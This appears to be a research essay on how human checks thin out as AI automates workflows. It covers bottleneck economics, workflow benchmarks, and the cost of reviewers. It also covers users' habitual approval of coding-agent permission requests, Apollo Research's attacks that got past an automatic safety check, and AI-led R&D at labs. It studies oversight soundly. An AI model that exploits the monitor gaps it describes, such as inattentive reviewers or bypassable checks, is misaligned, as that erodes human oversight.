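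With the same σ, the formula implies that output doubles if machines take over tasks that make up half of all costs, and rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. At 100%, output has no limit. The same curve produces both the stall and the jump because it is nearly flat at the start and very steep at the end. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes if no task requires people permanently. If some tasks do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve, and nearly all income goes to labour.

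Autor asks whether anyone would miss workers who stayed home. They would be missed while they are a bottleneck, because the value of their work then grows with the economy. Once machines can do every task, a person's work is worth only the computing power it saves.

AI may also take over the remaining tasks slowly. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models machines that improve with data, which economic activity produces as a by-product and which can carry over from one task to another. The economy in the model ends up partly or fully automated, depending on conditions, but even when it ends up fully automated, the process is always slow in the long run. A slow transition across an economy can still consist of abrupt changes in single workflows, if each loses its last bottleneck at a different time.

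### How often AI agents complete a whole workflow

In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) measured how far success at single steps carries over to a whole workflow. Before a large company buys or builds software, specialists usually review its security, contracts, cost and so on. Canale's test, DGF-Bench, contains 300 invented projects, each with a route of five or six such reviews. At every review, an AI model reads the project's files and chooses one of five decisions, from approval to refusal. It must also list the problems and the required actions, quote its evidence and stay within its authority. A review passes only if all of this is right, and a route passes only if all its reviews do. Three models produced 899 usable runs in September 2026.

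| Model | Right decision | Reviews passed | Complete routes passed | Routes expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 94.98% | 76.92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% | 83.29% | 42.33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95% | 74.18% | 24.67% | 19% |

For comparison, the last column shows the share of routes each model would complete if it failed every review independently at its average rate. All three models did somewhat better than this, so their failures must have clustered in certain projects or routes. Even so, the model that passed five in six reviews completed fewer than half of its routes.

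One weak step can account for much of the loss. Luna passed 97% of technical readiness reviews but only 33% of procurement reviews, where it nearly always made the right decision but often failed to document it as required. This probably explains why it completed only 20 of the 100 software-buying routes, compared with 52 and 55 out of 100 for the other two types of route.

Such a bottleneck can disappear quickly, as Gemini's results show. Gemini made the right decision in every review, and all 85 of its failures concerned the evidence it quoted. When Canale rescored the reviews and accepted quotations with the fields in a different order or the numbers in an equivalent format, Gemini's pass rate rose by 4 percentage points to 99.06% for reviews, and by 18 points to 94.98% for complete routes. A company might get a similar gain with the same model by having ordinary software copy the quotations,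 as Canale proposes.

The models were less reliable when they had to succeed repeatedly. Canale ran 15 of the projects three times with each model. Gemini completed the route all three times for nine projects, Luna for three and DeepSeek for none. Serious errors were rare, though. Gemini never approved a project that it should have stopped, and Luna and DeepSeek each did so once.

These results come from one author's work on invented projects, and the program that generated the projects also supplied the rules and the correct answers. The models received the important facts in a structured form. A conventional program without AI, given the same facts and rules, passed all 1,700 reviews. DGF-Bench therefore measures how well models follow written rules over a series of steps, and gives little evidence on whether they can extract the facts from a real company's files.

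Canale also shows that a step can need a person for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Two versions of one project had identical text in all 26 Word documents but different right decisions, because only a separate data file recorded the result of the supplier checks. Nobody could decide both cases correctly from the documents alone. A person may be doing such a step because she can open that file or phone a colleague, and the company could end her role by giving the software access to the file.

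METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures how they do on longer tasks. It estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its current tasks can measure. Many office workflows take less than 16 hours, but if a process fails half the time, someone still needs to check every result.

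### How gradual progress on tasks can change a workflow suddenly

AI seems to be improving steadily across many tasks at once. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), people with experience in the relevant jobs graded the answers of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. They judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Among the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

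AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short period. If the trend continues, AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

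The differences between these rates compound over a series of steps. Suppose a workflow has eight steps, AI has the same chance of success at each, and a mistake at any step makes the whole case fail. At 70% per step, 6% of cases succeed, compared with 36% at 88% and 78% at 97%. Raising the success rate at each step by about a quarter, from 70% to 88%, therefore makes the workflow six times as likely to succeed.

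This rise is steep but smooth, and the jump comes from how the firm responds. If nobody can tell which cases went wrong, the firm has to keep a person checking every case until the error rate is acceptable, and then it can end all the checks on the same day. If the software can flag its doubtful cases, the firm can let the others through much earlier and send people only the doubtful ones, which slowly become fewer. A task that AI does badly therefore keeps people on every case only if its errors are unpredictable.

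The step success rates in this calculation may also be too high for real workflows. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into each prompt and asked for at most 700 words, so their tasks exclude opening files, using other software and going back to a colleague with a question, which make up much of the work between departments. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates do not mean "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today". During the study period, the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

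METR's earlier data look more like a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues compare the two sets of results and find that the log-odds of success fall about four times as steeply with task length in METR's. They suspect the difference comes from the type of task, since METR's tasks were mostly research and software problems with more clearly defined answers. They also offer a model in which the AI completes a task only if it gets through a series of linked actions without a fatal error. In this model, success falls more steeply when the number of linked actions grows faster with task length. If the model is right, a workflow in which every step depends on the one before may behave more like METR's tasks than like separate pieces of office work.

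### How to tell a stall from a delay

A half-automated workflow, in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest, looks much the same today whether automation has stopped permanently or is about to go further. Higher pay for those people would not show which is true, because workers in Gans and Goldfarb's model can earn more for as long as a bottleneck remains, including the year before a machine removes it.

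Records of working time would be more useful. If the remaining staff spend longer on each case than before and do it better, the focus mechanism is operating, and the standard a tool must meet to replace them is rising. If they still spend two minutes on each case and the freed hours go elsewhere, they will probably stay only until a good enough tool arrives. Gans wants researchers to measure the time spent on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, as well as the quality of work on the tasks that people keep.

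A firm could also record why each case went to a person and compare the reasons across generations of AI models. If the same task still sends the same kind of case to a person after three generations, that is evidence of a lasting bottleneck. If the old reasons disappear and no new ones replace them, the bottleneck was temporary. The firm should separate cases that the AI got wrong from cases where it lacked access to a file or permission to act, since a new connection or a policy change could quickly fix a lack of access or permission.

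Repeating a test such as Canale's with newer models would also help. If the delayed-jump view is right, the pass rate for complete routes should rise by more percentage points than the pass rate for single reviews, as it did when he rescored Gemini's evidence. If the reviews improve on average but the routes do not, one or two steps are keeping the routes from passing, and it would then be worth checking whether those steps are improving at all.

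Trammell's model makes the most distinctive prediction, that the last tools to automate a cluster of related tasks save more working time than the first. If each further tool saves less time than the one before at firms that automate nearly everything, the model is wrong about their kind of work. Testing this requires firms that have already automated most of these tasks, and Grant Thornton's survey suggests that there are still few of them.

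## When does the last human check disappear?

A company may keep a person in a workflow to check the results even after software can do every task in it. In the invoice example, the manager's approval was such a check until the fifth purchase. Whether a check is worth paying for depends on how often the tool errs, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, what a missed error costs the firm and what the checking costs. The tool's error rate also affects how many errors the reviewer catches, because a reviewer who rarely finds one tends to look less closely.

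### What a check is worth to the firm

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the cost to the firm of a missed error and *c* the cost of checking one case. Checking a case saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average, so the check stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below *c*/(*d* × *L*).

The figures in this table are invented. A check costs $4, and a missed error does $200 of damage.

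| Errors the reviewer catches | Damage the firm bears | The check stops paying below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 2.5% |
| 20% | All | 10% |
| 80% | A quarter | 10% |
| 20% | A quarter | 40% |

A firm has less reason to keep a human check when the reviewer is inattentive or when other people bear the damage from errors. At an error rate of 5%, a careful reviewer prevents $8 of damage for every $4 she costs. If customers bear three-quarters of that damage, the firm saves only $2 and drops the check, even though the check saves the firm and its customers together twice what it costs.

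Making the firm pay for all the damage would not always restore the human check. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model who should be liable when AI systems make things up. They conclude that holding the operator liable, here the firm that uses the AI, can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. In the example, a fully liable firm with a 5% error rate would keep a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, but would drop one who catches 20% and pay the damages.

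If the firm bears all the damage, the check is worth its cost when the reviewer corrects more than one case in 50. A manager can find the correction rate in the firm's records, but a low rate can mean either that the tool makes few errors or that the reviewer misses many. Suppose the reviewer corrects one case in 100. If the tool errs in 1.25% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the firm should drop the check. If the tool errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 20%, the firm needs a more attentive reviewer. To tell which is true, the firm would have to measure the catch rate, for instance by planting known errors.

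The average cost of a missed error is also hard to know. If one missed error in 10,000 costs $1 million, it adds $100 to the average, but a firm that has never had such an error will probably leave it out of its estimate.

### Why rare errors weaken attention

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. As one reason, she cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour (quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation*, 2020). She was writing about operators who monitor a plant, and the half-hour limit may not carry over to office work such as approving invoices, where there is something new to read each time.

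Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to AI, concluding that a more accurate system can cost more to check. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon also found that firms may have to pay more to motivate people to check carefully as AI systems become more reliable.

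These effects can form a loop. Suppose the error rate of the tool in the example falls from 5% to 3%. A reviewer who still catches 80% of errors saves $4.80 a case, so the firm keeps her. But she now sees fewer errors and may become less attentive. If her catch rate falls to 50%, she saves only $3 a case, and the firm has a reason to drop the check, although the error rate is still above the original limit of 2.5%.

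Dropping her would be cheaper than keeping her as she is. With no check, errors cost the firm $6 a case. The check and the errors she misses now cost $7 together, and would cost $5.20 if she were attentive. Restoring her attention is therefore the best choice if it costs less than 80 cents a case. A firm that compares only the present check with no check will overlook this option.

Reviewers may also lose interest because they cannot see what their work achieves. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. A redesigned screen let them share their findings with each other and choose which conversations to review. This made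 the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that it mattered. The study examined how the tutors experienced the work, so it does not show whether they caught fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

### An experiment with flawed code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice an AI agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a silent defect. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

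Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they tried to check the code beyond running the compulsory tests, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance where the correct balance was zero.

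Participants also took longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. In the rule's terms, a higher catch rate may come with a higher cost per check, so a firm that gives reviewers less time per case may also lower the share of errors they catch.

One comparison suggests that attention fades after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Averaged over all task positions, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

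The experiment also provides little evidence about rare errors, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. It does show that people often miss errors even when they are common. Participants did better after seeing the results of their first three tasks, fixing 51% of the silent defects in the second round compared with 28% in the first. Feedback may have helped, though practice could also explain the improvement.

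In other fields, reviewers have also missed more than half of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 3% of ratings were wrong, reviewers with these rates would raise about seven false alarms for every error they caught, which the simple rule doesn't take into account. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

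### How people approve the actions of coding agents

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have either bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

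Most commands are safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. To test whether they do, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The dangerous command never ran. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

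Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of the difference must come from the content, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command. But people may also pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones.

Habit is a likely reason for the high approval rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Poor information is another likely reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. Because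 the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

People sometimes keep watching an agent after they switch off its approval requests. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), usage data show that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong. This works while they are at the screen, but less well if the agent runs overnight.

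### How a check thins out

A firm can phase out a human check gradually. At first, a person reviews every case. Later, she may review a random sample, then only the exceptions the tool flags. After that, she may act only when something signals a problem, such as an unusual monthly total or a complaint from a supplier. Finally, another AI system may take over the review. Firms can skip or combine stages, and there is little evidence on how often they follow this order.

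The next table shows what each stage would mean for 10,000 hypothetical invoices, 200 of which contain an error. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees. At the exceptions stage, the tool passes her the 1,000 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, which contain half of the errors.

| Stage | Invoices she sees before payment | Errors she catches | What the firm learns about the tool |
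|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 10,000 | 160 | Its error rate on all invoices |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 8 | Its error rate on all invoices, less precisely |
| Exceptions only | 1,000 | 80 | Its errors on invoices it doubts |
| Alerts only | None | None | Errors large enough to set off an alert |
| Review by another AI | None | None | What the second AI detects |

Reviewing fewer invoices can be an improvement. If each check costs $4 and each error costs $200, reviewing every invoice costs $40,000 and prevents $32,000 of damage, while reviewing only the exceptions costs $4,000 and prevents $16,000. The reviewer may also stay more alert, because one in ten exceptions contains an error, compared with one in 50 of all invoices. These benefits depend on the tool flagging the invoices that are more likely to be wrong. If the exceptions contained no more errors than the rest, she would catch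 only 16 errors instead of 80.

The random sample catches the fewest errors of the first three, but it lets the firm estimate how often the tool is wrong when it is confident. A firm that skips sampling and checks only exceptions can't tell whether checking the other 9,000 invoices would save more than it costs. If the tool's error rate on those invoices rises, nobody will notice until the damage appears. Checking a random 5% of them alongside the exceptions would solve this for $1,800.

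### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of a human check weakening. It tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

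The firm also had more active developers by then, so the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
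| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Human review thinned out mainly because the number of code changes grew faster than the amount of reviewing. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table hold for those two periods, the number of changes people reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, even though the percentage fell, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

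Volume also affects the rule for keeping a check. When reviewers are short of time, each review delays other work, so it costs the firm more. If this raised the cost of a check from $4 to $8 in the earlier example, the check would stop paying for itself once the error rate fell to 5%, instead of 2.5%. Such delays appeared in the study by He and colleagues. The slowest tenth of the changes that received a comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed human reviewers, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review.

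The results do not show that quality fell. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss service failures, code that is hard to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. The data also don't show how many errors reviewers caught before or after. Counting comments wouldn't settle this, because a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment, or comment and still miss the main problem.

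He and colleagues report the trends in review without trying to prove what caused them. AI-written code was as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month, so reviewers did not single it out for lighter treatment. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers spent on it, so the changes there may be larger than elsewhere.

Data from other organisations partly agree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all types of code change. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted changes by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 61% of agent-written changes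 in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, but notes that maintainers may inspect a change without recording it.

### Can another AI do the checking?

If people catch so few errors, a firm might do better to replace them with a second AI system. Anthropic's experiment supports this. Its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 143. Of the 116 commands the automatic check let through, the testers refused only 6. Having the testers review every command as well would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

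Anthropic ran this study itself, and because it sells Claude Code, it has an interest in agents that can work longer without stopping. It also asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the automatic check. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks Apollo had designed to get past it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

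AI review can also catch more errors when several systems do it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93 because each missed some errors that others caught. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which probably also add up when a firm combines several reviewers.

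All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* finds the same weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. None of the five kinds of remedy tested made the models usable for detecting omissions in single notes. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed most omissions, but they missed other errors about as often. Their task was different, so the comparison is only rough. An AI reviewer may therefore be good at noticing a wrong amount on an invoice but poor at noticing a missing credit note.

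Under the firm's rule, a good AI reviewer makes a human one much harder to justify. If the AI catches 89% of errors, only 11% are left for a human reviewer to find. With the earlier figures, the human check would pay for itself only if the original tool erred in more than about 23% of cases. At an original error rate of 2.5%, a missed error would have to cost over $1,800, instead of $200, to justify the check. That could happen if the errors an AI reviewer tends to miss are also the expensive ones, which is a reason to find out what kinds of error it misses before the human check is ended.

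*Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone must also check the AI reviewer, and that this chain of checks has to end with a person because a person is accountable for the result. That person could check a regular sample of the cases that both AI systems have passed, rather than every case, to see how often the systems fail together. But if the original tool errs in 2.5% of cases and the AI reviewer catches 89% of those errors, only about one case in 360 still contains an error, so the person checking the sample would also have trouble staying attentive.

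### Why a firm cannot easily bring the check back

A firm can quickly switch off an approval tool, but it may no longer have anyone who can do the tool's work. *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes Bainbridge's observation that skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process "may now be an inexperienced one". She meant physical skills in that passage, but the equivalent for invoices would be knowing which suppliers tend to bill twice or what a normal price is.

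The loss of skill makes a check harder to justify restoring. Suppose the firm in the example dropped its check when the error rate fell below 2.5%, and a new type of invoice later raises the rate to 5%. The original reviewer would now save $8 a case at a cost of $4. But if the people available take twice as long and catch half as many errors, a check costs $8 a case and saves only $4. The error rate would have to reach 10% before the check paid for itself. Between 2.5% and 10%, a firm would therefore keep a check it already had but not restore one it had dropped, even with the same tool and the same invoices.

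The firm could hire an experienced reviewer from elsewhere, unless other firms have automated the same work. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing junior tasks and later become managers. The more tasks firms leave to workers, the faster workers learn. Their skills are useful throughout the industry, so a firm that automates junior work bears almost none of the resulting loss of skill and ignores it when deciding what to automate.

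In this model, cheaper technology replaces people in junior tasks but also helps managers create new tasks from which juniors can learn. If workers can learn a lot on the job, the economy can settle in either of two states. In one, managers create enough new tasks, people learn quickly, and cheaper technology speeds up their learning. In the other, firms automate most junior work, people learn little, and cheaper technology can push learning down to zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call this outcome a human-capital trap, from which an economy cannot move smoothly to the better state. They would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones at the same rate, because a general tax on the technology would discourage both.

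Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) find in *Immiserizing Automation* that the supply of experienced people can shrink even if markets work perfectly. In their model, people choose between a career that starts with low-paid junior work and one that needs no experience. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than junior staff lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by about the same amount. With one set of values in their formula, a fall in junior pay from 40 to 36 raises senior pay from 60 to about 64.4. A young person loses 4 now and gains 4.4 perhaps twenty years later, and even at an interest rate of 1% a year the later gain is worth less than the loss. Fewer people therefore enter the career, and the economy's long-run output falls. If automation saves firms enough money, the gain in productivity outweighs this loss.

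Afrouzi and colleagues' empirical evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs than others, their workforces aged, and the pay gap between younger and older workers widened. Evidence on AI is more limited. They cite research showing that entry-level hiring in white-collar occupations exposed to AI has declined since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. They also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI acquired fewer of the skills they would need to advance.

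A shortage of reviewers would probably appear only after some years. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, workers who are already experienced when automation arrives gain from it, because their pay rises and they never had to accept the lower junior wage. A firm that drops its junior checkers today can still call on these experienced workers when something goes wrong, and it may not notice until they retire that nobody has been learning to replace them.

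## How far has this gone in software development and AI research?

Software development has more published figures on automation than any other kind of office work, and many of them come from companies that build AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code from which it builds its products. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent.

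Anthropic can trace 80% of its lines of production code to Claude. People typed less than the other 20%, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs generated some of the remaining code. The company's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures the share of code changes that went from idea to release without a person.

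### One code change, from idea to release

Suppose users report that the export button in an application has stopped working. Somebody has to decide the fault is worth fixing and describe the task. Someone or something then writes the new code, tests it, reviews it, merges it and releases it.

People still choose most of the goals. According to Anthropic, staff give Claude a goal and no longer need to give it a method, but Claude remains much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue. To track Claude's progress, the company picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons,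 and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

These percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

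Human involvement has fallen furthest in writing and testing code. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly does what the user asked without needing corrections. Claude itself judges the sessions, and even by its count, about one in four of the most open-ended ones failed or needed a person to correct the work.

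In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two to three days. A person noticed the problem and handed it over, but did little of the search for the cause.

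An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer adds some protection, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

Engineers at Anthropic also review code, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people read code no faster, an engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reviewing colleagues' changes would now need six hours. She could read less carefully, leave some changes to the automated reviewer, or let the queue grow. Anthropic does not report the share of changes merged without human review. At the company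 that He and colleagues studied, that share had reached 32% by April 2026.

Even less is known about the last steps. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reviewing each fix for ten minutes would have taken more than 130 hours, most of a working month. Anthropic does not say whether the engineer read them all, so a person may have checked each fix or approved them in bulk.

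### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the changes

The next table shows four invented companies. Each merges 100 changes a month, and in each of them AI writes 80% of the lines.

| How the lines divide | Changes that AI writes alone | Highest possible untouched share |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes four-fifths of every change | 0 | 0% |
| AI writes 10 changes of 3,600 lines each, people write 90 of 100 lines each | 10 | 10% |
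| AI writes 80 changes, people write 20, all of the same length | 80 | 80% |
| AI writes 99 changes of 100 lines each, people write one of 2,475 lines | 99 | 99% |

The last column gives only the upper limit of the untouched share. If an engineer reads every change before it merges, the share is 0% at all four companies, as it was at the invoice company while the manager still looked at every invoice. A company can therefore automate nearly all of its code writing, which used to take up much of its engineers' day, and still have a person touch every change.

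AI's share of code can also rise without any human step disappearing. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have built, the AI share is 80%, even though she does as much as before. Some of this happens at Anthropic, where staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because people can use it to produce a lot of code of very low value.

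### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, including work other than coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this measure, along with how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

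The index uses a 0 to 5 scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in the work of an AI company and rated how far current systems automate each one. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning lists as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

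Anthropic placed its own work on this scale by examining internal records, such as Slack messages, and using its own models to make the ratings. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Raj's *AI is now building AI* also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude does not yet operate fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

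By Anthropic's definition, the 26% is work that a person supervises. The increase since February suggests that staff now give one instruction where they used to give many, and see the result later. In the terms used for the data scientist's report, the AI chains have become longer. The index does not distinguish a supervisor who examines the result from one who only glances at it. The work would be at level 4 in both cases, although a supervisor who only glances at the result may have no influence on it.

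The method also has weaknesses. Chat messages record only what people chose to write, so a researcher's hour of thought may leave less trace than an agent's long progress report. If Anthropic uses a newer model for each round of ratings, part of any change in the ratings may come from the switch in models. Outsiders could test this by rating a sample of the same records. The scale is also new, and Epoch AI calls its list of tasks a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and has asked for corrections.

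Even a high score at level 5 would not show what share of projects need no people. Suppose AI one day did 26% of the work in each of the six categories autonomously, and every project passed through all six. If the autonomous work were all in the same projects, 26% of projects would run without people. If it were spread across projects independently in each category, the share would be 0.26^6, or about 3 projects in 10,000. The average over tasks would be the same in both cases, so Anthropic would have to follow individual projects from the first decision to the last to tell them apart.

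### Tasks of several hours and whole research projects

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The share of all attempts that succeeded without intervention must be even lower than the share of successes that did, if any attempts failed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's success rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic does not count a session as successful if Claude needed correcting. Many of OpenAI's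 successes might have failed that test.

The longest run of research steps without a person that Anthropic describes comes from an April 2026 project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress across the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

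People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. It took further work to find that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a good score on the set problem did not guarantee a useful result elsewhere.

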